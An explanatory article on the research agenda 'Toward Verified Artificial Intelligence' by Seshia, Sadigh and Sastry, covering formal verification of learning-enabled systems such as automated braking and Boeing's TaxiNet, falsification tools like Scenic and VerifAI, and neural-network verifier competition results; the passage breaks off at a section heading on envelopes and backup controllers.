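# "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry: the research agenda, its results and its reception

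## What the article is and the verification problem it starts from

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" is a research agenda by the computer scientists Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and S. Shankar Sastry. It appeared in July 2022 in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, and grew out of a 2016 white paper. It describes what would have to change in formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify, design and check chips and software, before they could give strong assurances about systems that contain machine learning. The authors name five areas in which existing techniques fall short and propose three principles for each.

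Seshia is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a pioneer of two techniques for automated reasoning about programs, according to *Sanjit A. Seshia*, a profile from CEDA, the electronic design council of the engineering society IEEE. Sadigh, an associate professor at Stanford, works on robot learning and human-robot interaction. She received her doctorate from Berkeley in 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Dorsa Sadigh*, so she was still a student there when the white paper came out. Sastry, a Berkeley professor who was dean of engineering from 2008 to 2018, studies the control of robots and of machines that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, according to CITRIS's *S. Shankar Sastry*. Their combined expertise covers verification, robotics and control, and nearly all the agenda's examples involve machines that move.

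Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry offer researchers in formal methods a view of where the real problems lie, and they sketch for other computer scientists how formal methods could help make AI trustworthy.

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" defines verified AI as the goal of building AI systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically specified requirements." Correctness is therefore always relative to the stated requirements, and a system can meet all of them and still do harm if they leave something out.

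### Three inputs and an answer

A formal verification problem has three inputs. S is a model of the system under examination, E is a model of the environment in which the system operates, and Φ (the Greek letter phi) is the property that the system should have. A program, the verifier, tries to work out whether S satisfies Φ when it runs in E. In symbols the question is whether

S ∥ E ⊨ Φ,

where ∥ stands for the two models running together and ⊨ for "satisfies". The output is yes or no.

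For a lift, S is the program that runs the motor and the doors, E describes what passengers can do with the buttons and how the cabin responds to the motor, and Φ is the requirement that the doors never open between floors. When the verifier returns "no", it typically supplies a counterexample, or error trace, which is a concrete run of the system that breaks the requirement. Here it would be a sequence of button presses and cabin movements that ends with the doors open between floors, and an engineer could replay it to find the fault. When the verifier returns "yes", some tools also supply a proof or certificate of correctness.

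A proved "yes" covers only the runs that the models allow, but it covers all of them, including those no tester would think of. If E contains no passenger who forces the doors by hand, the proof doesn't cover what happens when a passenger does so.

Engineers can check whether S satisfies Φ in several ways. Model checking automatically searches the states that a model can reach for one that violates the property. Theorem proving derives "S satisfies Φ" as a mathematical statement through logical steps that a computer checks, often with a person supplying the key ideas. Many tools for both methods rely on a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and decides whether any assignment of values makes it true. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver does the same for formulas that can also contain, for example, arithmetic. To look for a bug, a tool can write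 "S violates Φ within a given number of steps" as a formula and pass it to the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, no run of up to that length violates the property. Chip designers use such methods routinely, and programmers have applied them widely to find bugs in software.

Synthesis is a more ambitious task, in which an engineer supplies only Φ and E and a program generates an S that satisfies them. In slides for a talk on verified AI, Seshia described specification as what the system must or must not do, verification as why it meets or fails to meet the specification, and synthesis as how to build a system that meets it.

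### The picture before AI

Nothing in this scheme is specific to AI. Seshia had already used the same three-input diagram, with almost the same wording around it, in *Sciduction* (2012), a position paper on verification and synthesis in general. He called the diagram "somewhat high-level and idealized" and described the problems that each input causes even for ordinary software.

Engineers often have to derive the system model S from existing code by abstracting away low-level detail. The specification Φ is rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, so deciding when verification is finished means asking "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?" The environment model E is usually written by hand, and an error in it can hide a bug. Seshia gave timing as an example. Whether a program finishes soon enough depends on the processor and memory it runs on, and modeling even a relatively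 simple microcontroller could take several months. If a design includes third-party components, the engineer may not have all the details needed to model them.

He also pointed out that the diagram leaves out inputs that success often depends on. A verifier may need hints from a person, such as an invariant (a statement that stays true at every step of a program) or a way of breaking the design into parts. Synthesis is typically harder than verification. Checking that two simple logic circuits compute the same function belongs to a difficult class of problems called NP-complete, yet industry solves such problems every day. Building a circuit from a fixed set of components belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder, and in 2012 it worked in practice only in very limited settings.

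In 2012, Seshia listed the main obstacles as modelling systems and environments, writing good specifications, and the computational complexity of the underlying problems. These obstacles, under slightly different names, make up most of the list in the AI agenda. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry are therefore arguing that machine learning makes known difficulties much worse and in places changes their nature. Since the two lists overlap, a failure to verify an AI system may have causes that are not specific to AI.

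### How much "verified" covers

In "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence", Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry say that formal methods is at its core about proof, but they define the field broadly. They count any technique that uses some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis, including the simulation of hardware designs and the testing of software where a formal specification or model guides the choice of tests.

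Formal methods, in the authors' sense, range from proving a theorem about all runs of a model to falsification, which is a search for a counterexample, usually in simulation. The search may stop because it found a counterexample or because time ran out. A search that finds none gives some grounds for confidence, depending on how well it covered the possibilities, but it proves nothing about the runs it did not try. Much of the practical work on systems with neural networks is closer to falsification than to proof, and the agenda's running example shows why.

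### The braking system

The example is an automated emergency braking system, which should detect an obstacle in front of a car and apply the brakes in time. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, introduced it the year after the white paper. A cyber-physical system is one that joins computation to a physical process, and this one has three main parts:

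- a sensor, made up of a camera and a deep neural network that classifies what the camera sees;
- a controller, which regulates acceleration and braking according to the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle;
- the "plant", the engineers' term for the thing under control, here the relevant parts of the vehicle, such as the transmission.

Together with the road, these parts form a closed loop. The network's output affects the brakes, the brakes change the car's speed and position, and the new position changes the next picture the network receives. Nobody can therefore tell from one picture alone whether a wrong label on it will do no harm or will delay the brakes when they are needed.

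Dreossi and colleagues ask whether the distance between the car and an obstacle ahead always stays above 5 metres. If d(t) is that distance at time t, the requirement Φ is that d(t) > 5 for every t in the run. This requirement looks simple, but the full problem is harder to write down.

**The system, S.** Control engineers are familiar with the controller and the vehicle, though Dreossi and colleagues note that companies often build such systems in languages without a clear formal meaning and with third-party parts whose workings are opaque. The network adds a difficulty of scale. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry used networks with up to 60 million parameters in versions of this example. The input is also large. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible images, a number with more than four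 million digits. The camera delivers a stream of these images.

**The environment, E.** The lift's designer knows what buttons there are, but a car's designer does not know how many other vehicles and pedestrians will be on the road or how each will behave. The environment also includes people inside the car, since a semi-autonomous vehicle has a driver who may brake, steer or do nothing.

**The requirement, Φ.** A fixed gap of 5 metres is a convenient requirement, but it defines safety poorly. A car that creeps up to the end of a queue at a traffic light breaks the rule without endangering anyone, while at motorway speed 5 metres is far too little. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe the requirement more loosely, as keeping a safe distance from any other agent or object, and acknowledge that there are "many nuances" to it. A requirement on the network by itself is even harder to write. To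 state formally that the network recognises pedestrians correctly, one would need a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" describes this as extremely difficult, if not impossible, and the difficulty would remain if engineers replaced the network with another kind of program.

Dreossi and colleagues write that for models of this kind, with highly non-linear dynamics and sometimes components that the analyst cannot look inside, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness", so their tool searches for failures. It stops when it finds a run of the whole system that breaks the requirement or when it exhausts its computing budget. The agenda's standard illustration of verified AI is therefore a system that this method, at least, cannot prove correct.

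### From white paper to article

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's agenda began as a white paper for a June 2016 event on how to make AI systems safe and controllable, where Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a public meeting. The announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported that many technical leaders believed confidence in the safety of AI had become the main limit on its use. Its example of a hard case was an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organisers wanted to bring AI researchers together with the "assurance community", the people who certify that critical systems work. They planned an open call for white papers for a technical workshop the day before the public meeting.

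The programme for the two days, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), shows the paper's intended audience. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, and the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell spoke at the technical workshop. The public meeting had a session on mathematical models and reasoning, whose speakers included Jeannette Wing of Microsoft, and another on systems and safety engineering.

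The authors revised the preprint in October 2017, when they made the largest change to its structure, and again in July 2020. The magazine version, published in 2022, has "Toward" in its title where the preprint has "Towards".

| Version | Definition of verified AI | The five challenges |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, 2016 | Systems that provably meet mathematically stated requirements | Environment modelling; specification; modelling of learning systems; generation of training data; scalability of verification engines |
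| Revision, October 2017 | Systems with "strong, ideally provable, assurances" of meeting such requirements | Environment modelling; specification; modelling of learning systems; computational engines, now including data generation; correct-by-construction design |
| Article, July 2022 | As in 2017 | The same five areas |

In 2017 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry merged two challenges, the generation of training data and the scalability of engines. That made room for correct-by-construction design, which means building a system to meet its specification from the start. They called this "perhaps the toughest challenge of all", because a full solution would need solutions to the other four. They also saw a reason not to wait for those solutions, since a system designed with verification in mind might be easier to model and check.

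The new definition is the more important change. A system that has only survived a long search for failures can fit the later wording but not the 2016 wording. The change is consistent with the 2017 text, where Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expected the synthesis of correct-by-construction AI systems to be "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, such as autonomous driving. For those settings they proposed combining checks at design time with monitoring and recovery while the system runs. Since they had given up on complete proof in advance for the domain they worked in, it would have been hard to keep requiring it in the definition.

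The number of principles grew from five in the 2017 text to 15 in the article, mostly through added detail. Each challenge had one broad principle in 2017, and by 2022 the authors had split each challenge into parts and matched them with three principles. The article also reports on Scenic and VerifAI, two open-source tools that the authors and their colleagues had built by then using this approach. CACM released a video with the article, *Toward Verified AI*, in which Seshia discusses the work.

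### The scope the authors claim

"Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" aims to cover the whole range of AI systems and the processes by which people design them, not just neural networks or a single training method. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry say that their views come from autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, where safety failures are most pressing. They say they believe the ideas "apply more broadly", but the article does not demonstrate this. The applications their group lists are in driving, aircraft and robotics, so in practice they have shown that the ideas apply only across a range of physical machines.

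In the braking example, the parts are hard to describe, but the outcome to avoid is a physical event, and a simulator can measure the distance between two cars. It is much less clear what quantity would replace d(t) for a program that gives legal advice or writes software to order. This question has become more pressing since 2024, when the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals set out a similar scheme for AI in general, with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry claimed less, presenting formal methods as one of several complementary approaches to trustworthy AI.

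## Describing the environment, the requirement and the learned component

A verifier can't start until someone has written E, Φ and S in a form it can process. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry devote one challenge to each of these inputs and propose three principles for each challenge.

### The environment

When engineers verify a printer driver, they usually assume that the environment can do anything its interface permits. This model is nondeterministic, meaning that it lists what may happen next but gives no probabilities. It often includes behaviour that never occurs in practice. If the proof succeeds, the extra behaviour does no harm, because a driver that works in every modelled case also works in the real ones.

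If a model of road traffic lets nearby cars do anything, some sequence of their moves always ends in a crash, whatever the controller does, and the verifier reports that sequence as a bug. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) warned in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that such spurious reports would make verification useless in practice.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose using probabilities where the data support them and nondeterminism elsewhere. A Markov decision process allows both. Each state has a set of choices, and each choice leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Probabilities learned from data are uncertain, so a convex Markov decision process replaces the fixed numbers with ranges (more exactly, convex sets). Suppose recordings suggest that the driver ahead has a 1% to 3% chance of braking sharply in a given second. The verifier uses the worst value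 in that range, so its result holds for all the others. That result is a limit on the probability of a crash rather than a proof that no crash is possible.

Verification also requires a model of human drivers. Hand-written models miss much of the variation in how people drive, while learned ones depend on the quality of the data and the features the designer chose. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose starting with a template from experts, filling it in with data from volunteers in driving simulators, and having the car keep updating it on the road. They call for guarantees on how accurately such models predict behaviour but do not provide any.

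The remaining difficulty is that the designer doesn't know everything that belongs in the model. For this the authors propose introspective environment modelling, which starts from the system. Given S and Φ, an algorithm looks for an assumption A such that S satisfies Φ in every environment where A holds. Ideally A is the weakest such assumption, the one that excludes the fewest environments, because a car that is safe only on an empty road is of little use. The car must also be able to check A with its sensors as it drives, and if there is a human operator, A should translate into an explanation they can understand.

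These demands can conflict. Seshia and colleagues describe a car that tracks traffic lights, the number and speed of nearby vehicles, and the likely intentions of their drivers. The weakest assumption might concern something no sensor can detect, such as whether a child is standing behind a parked van. The engineer would then need a stronger assumption, perhaps that no van is parked close to the lane, and the car would lose its guarantee more often. In 2017 the authors reported that algorithms could extract usable assumptions in simple cases, and they gave the same assessment in 2022.

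### From a simulated crossing to a real one

Scenic, a programming language from the authors' group, has provided a direct test of the first of these principles. An engineer uses it to describe a scene and give distributions for whatever should vary. A program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, for example, might specify the distribution of gaps between cars and allow any three-lane road in a city as the location. Each sample from the program is a concrete scene for a simulator.

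Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, examined how well such scenes carry over to a real car. The team, which included Seshia, built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California. Their Scenic program described a self-driving car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. It varied when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far they walked before pausing (4 to 7 metres) and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds). The requirement was that the centres of car and pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so the car could meet this requirement with its bumper only just over 0.4 metres from the pedestrian's centre.

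Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% broke the requirement. The team drew the three numbers uniformly from their ranges and had no data on how often real pedestrians behave in each way, so the 2% is not an accident rate. They then picked seven cases and replayed them on the track in 23 runs, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform and a Lincoln car running the open-source driving software Apollo.

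| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases) | 8 | 5, including one collision | 3 |
| Safe, but close to a failure (3 cases) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Comfortably safe (2 cases) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The simulator was therefore a good guide to which cases were dangerous. If the runs were independent, the failures would be this concentrated in the first row by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the runs came from just seven cases, and the team did not test one group of simulated failures on the track because the equipment could not easily reproduce them.

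Individual runs matched far less well. In one case the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. In another it was 4.78 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 metres across five track runs. Some of this scatter came from the equipment, since a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

To separate such errors from those of the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths, in metres or seconds. If that deviation is small enough, an engineer can transfer a guarantee from the simulation to the road. On average, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, and repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to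 4. The team concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. An engineer can therefore specify environments precisely in Scenic and still get an inaccurate simulation of them.

The team also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. They attributed the collision to a perception failure, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo typically alternated between yielding and overtaking.

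### The requirement

A check of the detector alone would have missed five of those six failures, which is a good reason to state the requirement for the whole car. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry give the same advice for a different reason, which is that nobody can define "pedestrian" over pixels. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes a similar point about formalising correctness, adding that if people could do it, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore." The first principle for specification in "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence" is therefore to specify the system's end-to-end behaviour and derive from it what the detector has to do.

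In an example with illustrative numbers, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the detector reports the obstacle, then decelerate it at 8 m/s². The car covers 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres before the brakes act and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, so it needs 29 metres to stop. If Φ requires a gap of 2 metres, the detector must report the obstacle by the time the car is 31 metres away.

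This constraint on the detector isn't stated in terms of pixels, and it separates harmful errors from harmless ones, such as missing the obstacle at 60 metres but finding it at 35. The constraint also depends on the state of the car. At 10 m/s, the same calculation gives 10.25 metres. It assumes that the detector keeps detecting the obstacle after first finding it.

The second principle is to combine yes-or-no requirements with quantitative ones. Machine learning engineers usually express goals as costs or rewards, whereas a classical specification is simply true or false of a run. Some logics provide both a verdict and a robustness value. For the requirement above, the value is the smallest distance during the run minus 2 metres:

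- If the detector first reports the obstacle at 35 metres, the car stops 6 metres short of it and the value is +4.
- If the first report comes at 30 metres, the car stops 1 metre short and the value is −1. There is no collision, but the run breaks the requirement.

When Φ joins several conditions with "and", its value is the smallest of the conditions' values. A metre of distance then counts as much as a metre per second of speed, unless the engineer rescales them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also mention rulebooks, which arrange requirements in a hierarchy. For example, avoiding a pedestrian can take priority over staying in lane.

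Labelled examples are often the only statement of what a learned component should do. The third principle, specification mining, uses algorithms to infer a general rule from examples or observed behaviour. Seshia and colleagues argue that a "likely" specification is enough for testing a component, because the exact requirement applies to the whole system. The weakness is that a mined rule has the same gaps as its data. If the recordings contain no pedestrians at night, the algorithm has no basis for a rule about them.

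### Finding the errors that matter

In the braking example somebody already knows at what distance the detector responds. For a real network that has to be discovered, and there are far too many possible images to try. The compositional falsification method of Dreossi and colleagues narrows the search in four steps:

1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, simulate the car from many starting speeds and distances, and record which starts are safe.
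2. Do the same with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starts that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. This is the "region of uncertainty", where the network's answers can decide the outcome.
4. Look for images from this region that the real network misclassifies, and run the complete system on them.

The first two steps need no images, but they rest on the assumption that a network that is sometimes wrong never does more harm than one that is always wrong. This is plausible for a simple brake, but less so for a planner like Apollo's, which can switch back and forth between two manoeuvres.

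In the main experiment the simulated car started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. Radar covered the last 30 metres, so the camera mattered only at greater distances. Dreossi and colleagues simplified the requirement to "no collision". They tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two widely used image classifiers, on pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. In 1,000 sampled pictures, AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and to recognise those in either lane.

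Some of these errors caused crashes. With a dim picture of a car in the middle of the road, starting at 25 mph and 40 metres gave a robustness value of −24.60. Starting at 27 mph and 45 metres gave −23.86, but the value rose to +9.09 when the researchers moved the obstacle sideways to a position where AlexNet recognised it. Other suspected failures, including a start at 28 mph and 50 metres, were harmless. Inception-v3 made an isolated error on a car less than 5 metres away, but this had no effect because the system does not use the camera at that range.

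The researchers also trained a small network to recognise cows in a driving simulator. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of errors. Most of the errors they tried in the simulator led to a collision. High average accuracy evidently does little to show that a car is safe when the errors cluster in situations where it needs to brake.

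These experiments support the principle of starting from the whole system, at least for finding bugs. Dreossi and colleagues note that proving safety would require a verifier for the two simplified systems and a way to cover the entire region of uncertainty, and they left this to future work. In the AlexNet experiment, a person also had to define how the pictures correspond to the car's situation.

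### The learned component

The three features of the desert scene form a small semantic feature space. Using such a space is one of the authors' three principles for modelling learned components. A search over raw pixels would mostly test images that no camera will ever take. A search over positions, colours and times of day covers far fewer dimensions, and its counterexamples are meaningful to an engineer. Noise in a few arbitrary pixels can also fool a network, but those failures reveal less about what will go wrong on the road. However, the semantic search needs a renderer to turn each scene into an image, and its results are only as realistic as those images.

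Another principle is abstraction, which replaces the network with something simpler to analyse. Networks in the authors' examples have up to 60 million parameters, so nobody can examine every combination of internal values. A tool can instead track the range of values that each unit may take. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each copy it, and the output is the difference between them. The true output is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the ranges must allow for anything from −1 to 1. These bounds are safe because they include every possible output, but they may be too loose to prove the property. The tool can tighten them by splitting the input range into smaller pieces, or by recording that both units depend on x in the same way.

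Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also suggest that learned components should explain their predictions in a form that formal tools can use. This would simplify the model and help engineers trace a failure to its source. They describe it as a direction for research, and it is the least developed of the three principles. None of the three fully deals with a system that keeps learning after its release. Engineers would have to verify such a system again as it changes, or verify it together with all its possible future versions.

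### What neural network verifiers can prove

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry acknowledged in 2022 that tools for verifying neural networks in isolation were improving, but said this was not enough. The latest results support both points. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, tracks how each unit's value depends on the input and splits the problem into cases when its bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track by proof or counterexample.

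| Network | Property | Result of the winning tool |
|---|---|---|
| 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 13,000 parameters and 5 inputs each | Ten requirements on the advice they give | All 186 questions settled: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 proofs out of 18 |
| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 proofs out of 200 |
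| A reduced YOLO object detector, images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object | 66 proofs out of 72 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label survives changes to the pixels, at five strengths | No proofs, 36 counterexamples out of 45 |

Size alone is no longer the barrier, since VGG16 has more than twice as many parameters as the largest network in the authors' examples. The rows are not directly comparable, because the designers of the transformer test had removed the easy cases. They had also removed images with known counterexamples, so the test is a poor check on whether a tool's proofs are correct, including those that ACT reported for all 200 cases. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. In the long term,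 the organisers want to make tools supply proofs that others can check. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months, so AI is already speeding up the construction of verifiers.

The properties being verified are still narrow. Most of the image tests check whether a label survives a small disturbance of one particular picture, and a network can pass while being wrong about the next picture. Some tests use semantic features, with mixed results. In one, the camera moves, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another test uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its designers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the inputs become the aircraft's position and heading plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions,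 proving in 59 of them that the steering stays close to a simpler model. These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce.

Language models present a different problem, because their input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every sequence, and recommends restricting the inputs to a set with a formal structure. The competition's own language test avoids this problem because the tools don't check the language model itself. The model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools check a 4,000-parameter classifier that uses those numbers to screen medical questions or recognise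 when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Ladner and colleagues list 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples for this test, all about the classifier.

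## Checking, designing and safeguarding the system

Verifying a network in isolation ignores how the vehicle moves in response to its outputs. But when the whole car or aircraft is verified, a verifier may not be able to reach an answer, even with complete descriptions of the system S, the environment E and the required property Φ. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's fourth challenge is how to compute that answer. Their fifth is how to build systems that need less checking afterwards.

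### Why there may be no exact answer

A car with automatic brakes is a hybrid system because its speed and position change continuously while its controller switches between modes such as cruising and braking. Even when the motion within each mode follows simple linear equations, it is undecidable whether such a system can ever reach a given state, meaning no program can answer the question correctly in every case.

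No general method can decide whether a hybrid system will reach a given mode, because such a system can imitate a computer. Suppose a variable x starts at 1, and the system has one mode switch that halves x and another that doubles it. After n halvings x equals 1/2ⁿ, so it stores the whole number n. Halving x adds one to that number, doubling x subtracts one, and checking whether x equals 1 shows whether the number is zero. Two such counters and a finite set of modes are enough to run any computer program. A general method for deciding whether the system reaches its "finished" mode would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

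Engineers can still verify particular hybrid systems, and no physical quantity can store an arbitrarily large number. But a verification tool for this whole class of models must sometimes approximate, stop without an answer or run forever.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry treat verification as optimisation over the semantic feature space. Let θ be a list of features, such as the time of day and the starting position, and let ρ(θ) be the robustness value of the simulated run that starts from them. The tool searches for the θ that minimises ρ(θ), and any run with a value below zero is a counterexample. The values also guide the search. If three runs end with margins of 6, 4 and 1 metres, it makes sense to keep changing θ the same way, but if each run were only recorded as a pass, this trend would not be visible.

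The group's VerifAI toolkit runs this loop with several search methods. One draws points at random, and another uses a Halton sequence, which spreads them evenly. Cross-entropy sampling draws more often from regions where earlier runs did worst. None of these methods can show that it has found the true minimum, since a narrow dip below zero may lie between the points it tried.

### Generating data under constraints

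A search for failures returns unusual cases, but a training set also needs variety and some resemblance to the real world. For this Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommend control improvisation, a theory of random generators that satisfy three conditions:

- The hard constraint defines what is legal. In every generated traffic scene, for example, cars must be on the road and must not overlap.
- The soft constraint concerns similarity to real examples. In the usual formulation, at least a stated share of the outputs must be similar enough.
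- The randomness requirement restricts the distribution, for instance by capping the probability of any single output, so that the generator cannot keep repeating a few scenes.

These conditions can be impossible to meet together. Suppose there are 100 legal scenes, 90% of the output must resemble recorded traffic, and no scene may have a probability above 2%. If 60 of the scenes resemble the recordings, a generator can meet the conditions by giving each of them a probability of 1.5% and each of the other 40 a probability of 0.25%. If only 40 resemble the recordings, their combined probability can be at most 80%, so no generator meets all three conditions.

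Deciding whether a generator exists involves counting scenes, which is hard when a formula defines them and there are too many to list. The approach therefore depends on progress in model counting, the problem of counting a formula's solutions. In 2022 the authors described the theory as still in its infancy.

### Contracts between components

Engineers make large verification problems manageable by splitting them into smaller ones. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component guarantees when certain assumptions hold. For example, the contract for a square-root procedure might state that if the input is not negative, the square of the result will be close to the input. Anyone who establishes that the input is not negative can rely on this guarantee without examining how the procedure works.

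In the braking example, the brakes' contract could guarantee a safe gap on the assumption that the detector reports obstacles early enough. The detector's contract would then have to guarantee those reports and specify the images for which the guarantee holds. Nobody can write a full contract for this learned component, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, so the brakes' assumption can't be proved.

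For such components, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry in effect suggest a partial contract, inferred from the whole system as in the compositional falsification of Dreossi and colleagues. Engineers can use it to see where the detector has to be correct and where to concentrate their tests, but someone still has to find evidence that the detector is correct in those cases.

Contracts for learned components also need to handle probabilities. One question in the 2022 article is when two perception models, one for camera images and one for laser scans, are more reliable together than alone. If each misses 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss 1 obstacle in 10,000. If fog makes them miss the same obstacles, both miss 1 in 100, and the second model adds nothing. A contract that specifies only each model's error rate cannot distinguish these cases.

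### A learner and an oracle

Correct-by-construction design would make much of this checking part of the building process. For a learned component, the authors' main proposal is formal inductive synthesis, which means constructing something from examples so that it satisfies a formal specification. It usually pairs a learning algorithm with an oracle, a program that answers queries about the learner's proposals:

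1. The learner trains a candidate network on the examples it has.
2. The oracle looks for a situation in which the whole system, using that network, violates Φ.
3. If the oracle finds one, it returns the counterexample. The engineer adds this case, with the right answer, to the training data, and the learner trains again.
4. If the oracle finds none, the loop stops.

The loop ends in a proof only if the oracle is a verifier that covers every case. The loop may also not converge, because retraining changes the network's behaviour everywhere and can introduce new errors while removing old ones.

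### The taxiing aircraft

The group's main industrial test of these ideas was on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet in one round of finding failures, diagnosing them and retraining. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A handwritten controller then steers the aircraft.

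Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. To test a wider range of situations, the researchers let it start up to 8 metres to either side and up to 30 degrees off course. For these runs they relaxed the requirement, giving the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline and requiring it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second simulation. They varied six features: two for position on the runway, plus heading, cloud type, rain and time of day. Boeing did not initially tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they didn't know in advance where the gaps in the training data might be.

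In more than 4,000 random runs in the flight simulator X-Plane, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Plotting the results against each feature revealed several kinds of failure. TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

A third pattern was harder to explain. Performance rose and fell on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the images after noon and moved across them. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

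They then repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's estimates with the true position and heading. Every run met the requirement, so the failures came from the network rather than the controller. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues had proposed using fault localisation, an established technique in formal methods, in this way.

For retraining, the team generated new images from its own scene descriptions, keeping the data sets the same size as Boeing's.

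| Version of the network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly sampled scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more scenes near the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but even the last version still typically strayed several metres at the intersection. It also did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway.

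The gain from 55% to 82% is large, but the new training scenes came from the same description as the test scenes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a closer match between training and test conditions, and the experiment doesn't show how the network would do at another airport. The percentages also depend on how often the researchers included difficult starts, so they don't measure how often the network would fail in ordinary taxiing.

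Another experiment is relevant to the loop of learner and oracle. The team took the network that scored 82% and trained it further with 20% more data. Adding random scenes raised the score to 85%. Adding scenes from a distribution that VerifAI had learned to concentrate on failures left it at 82%, and adding only images of the intersection lowered it to 73%. Training a network on its own failures can therefore work less well than giving it more varied data.

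Fremont and colleagues called the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", but noted that TaxiNet was a prototype Boeing didn't intend to deploy. They did not prove anything about the runs they hadn't simulated.

### Envelopes and backup controllers

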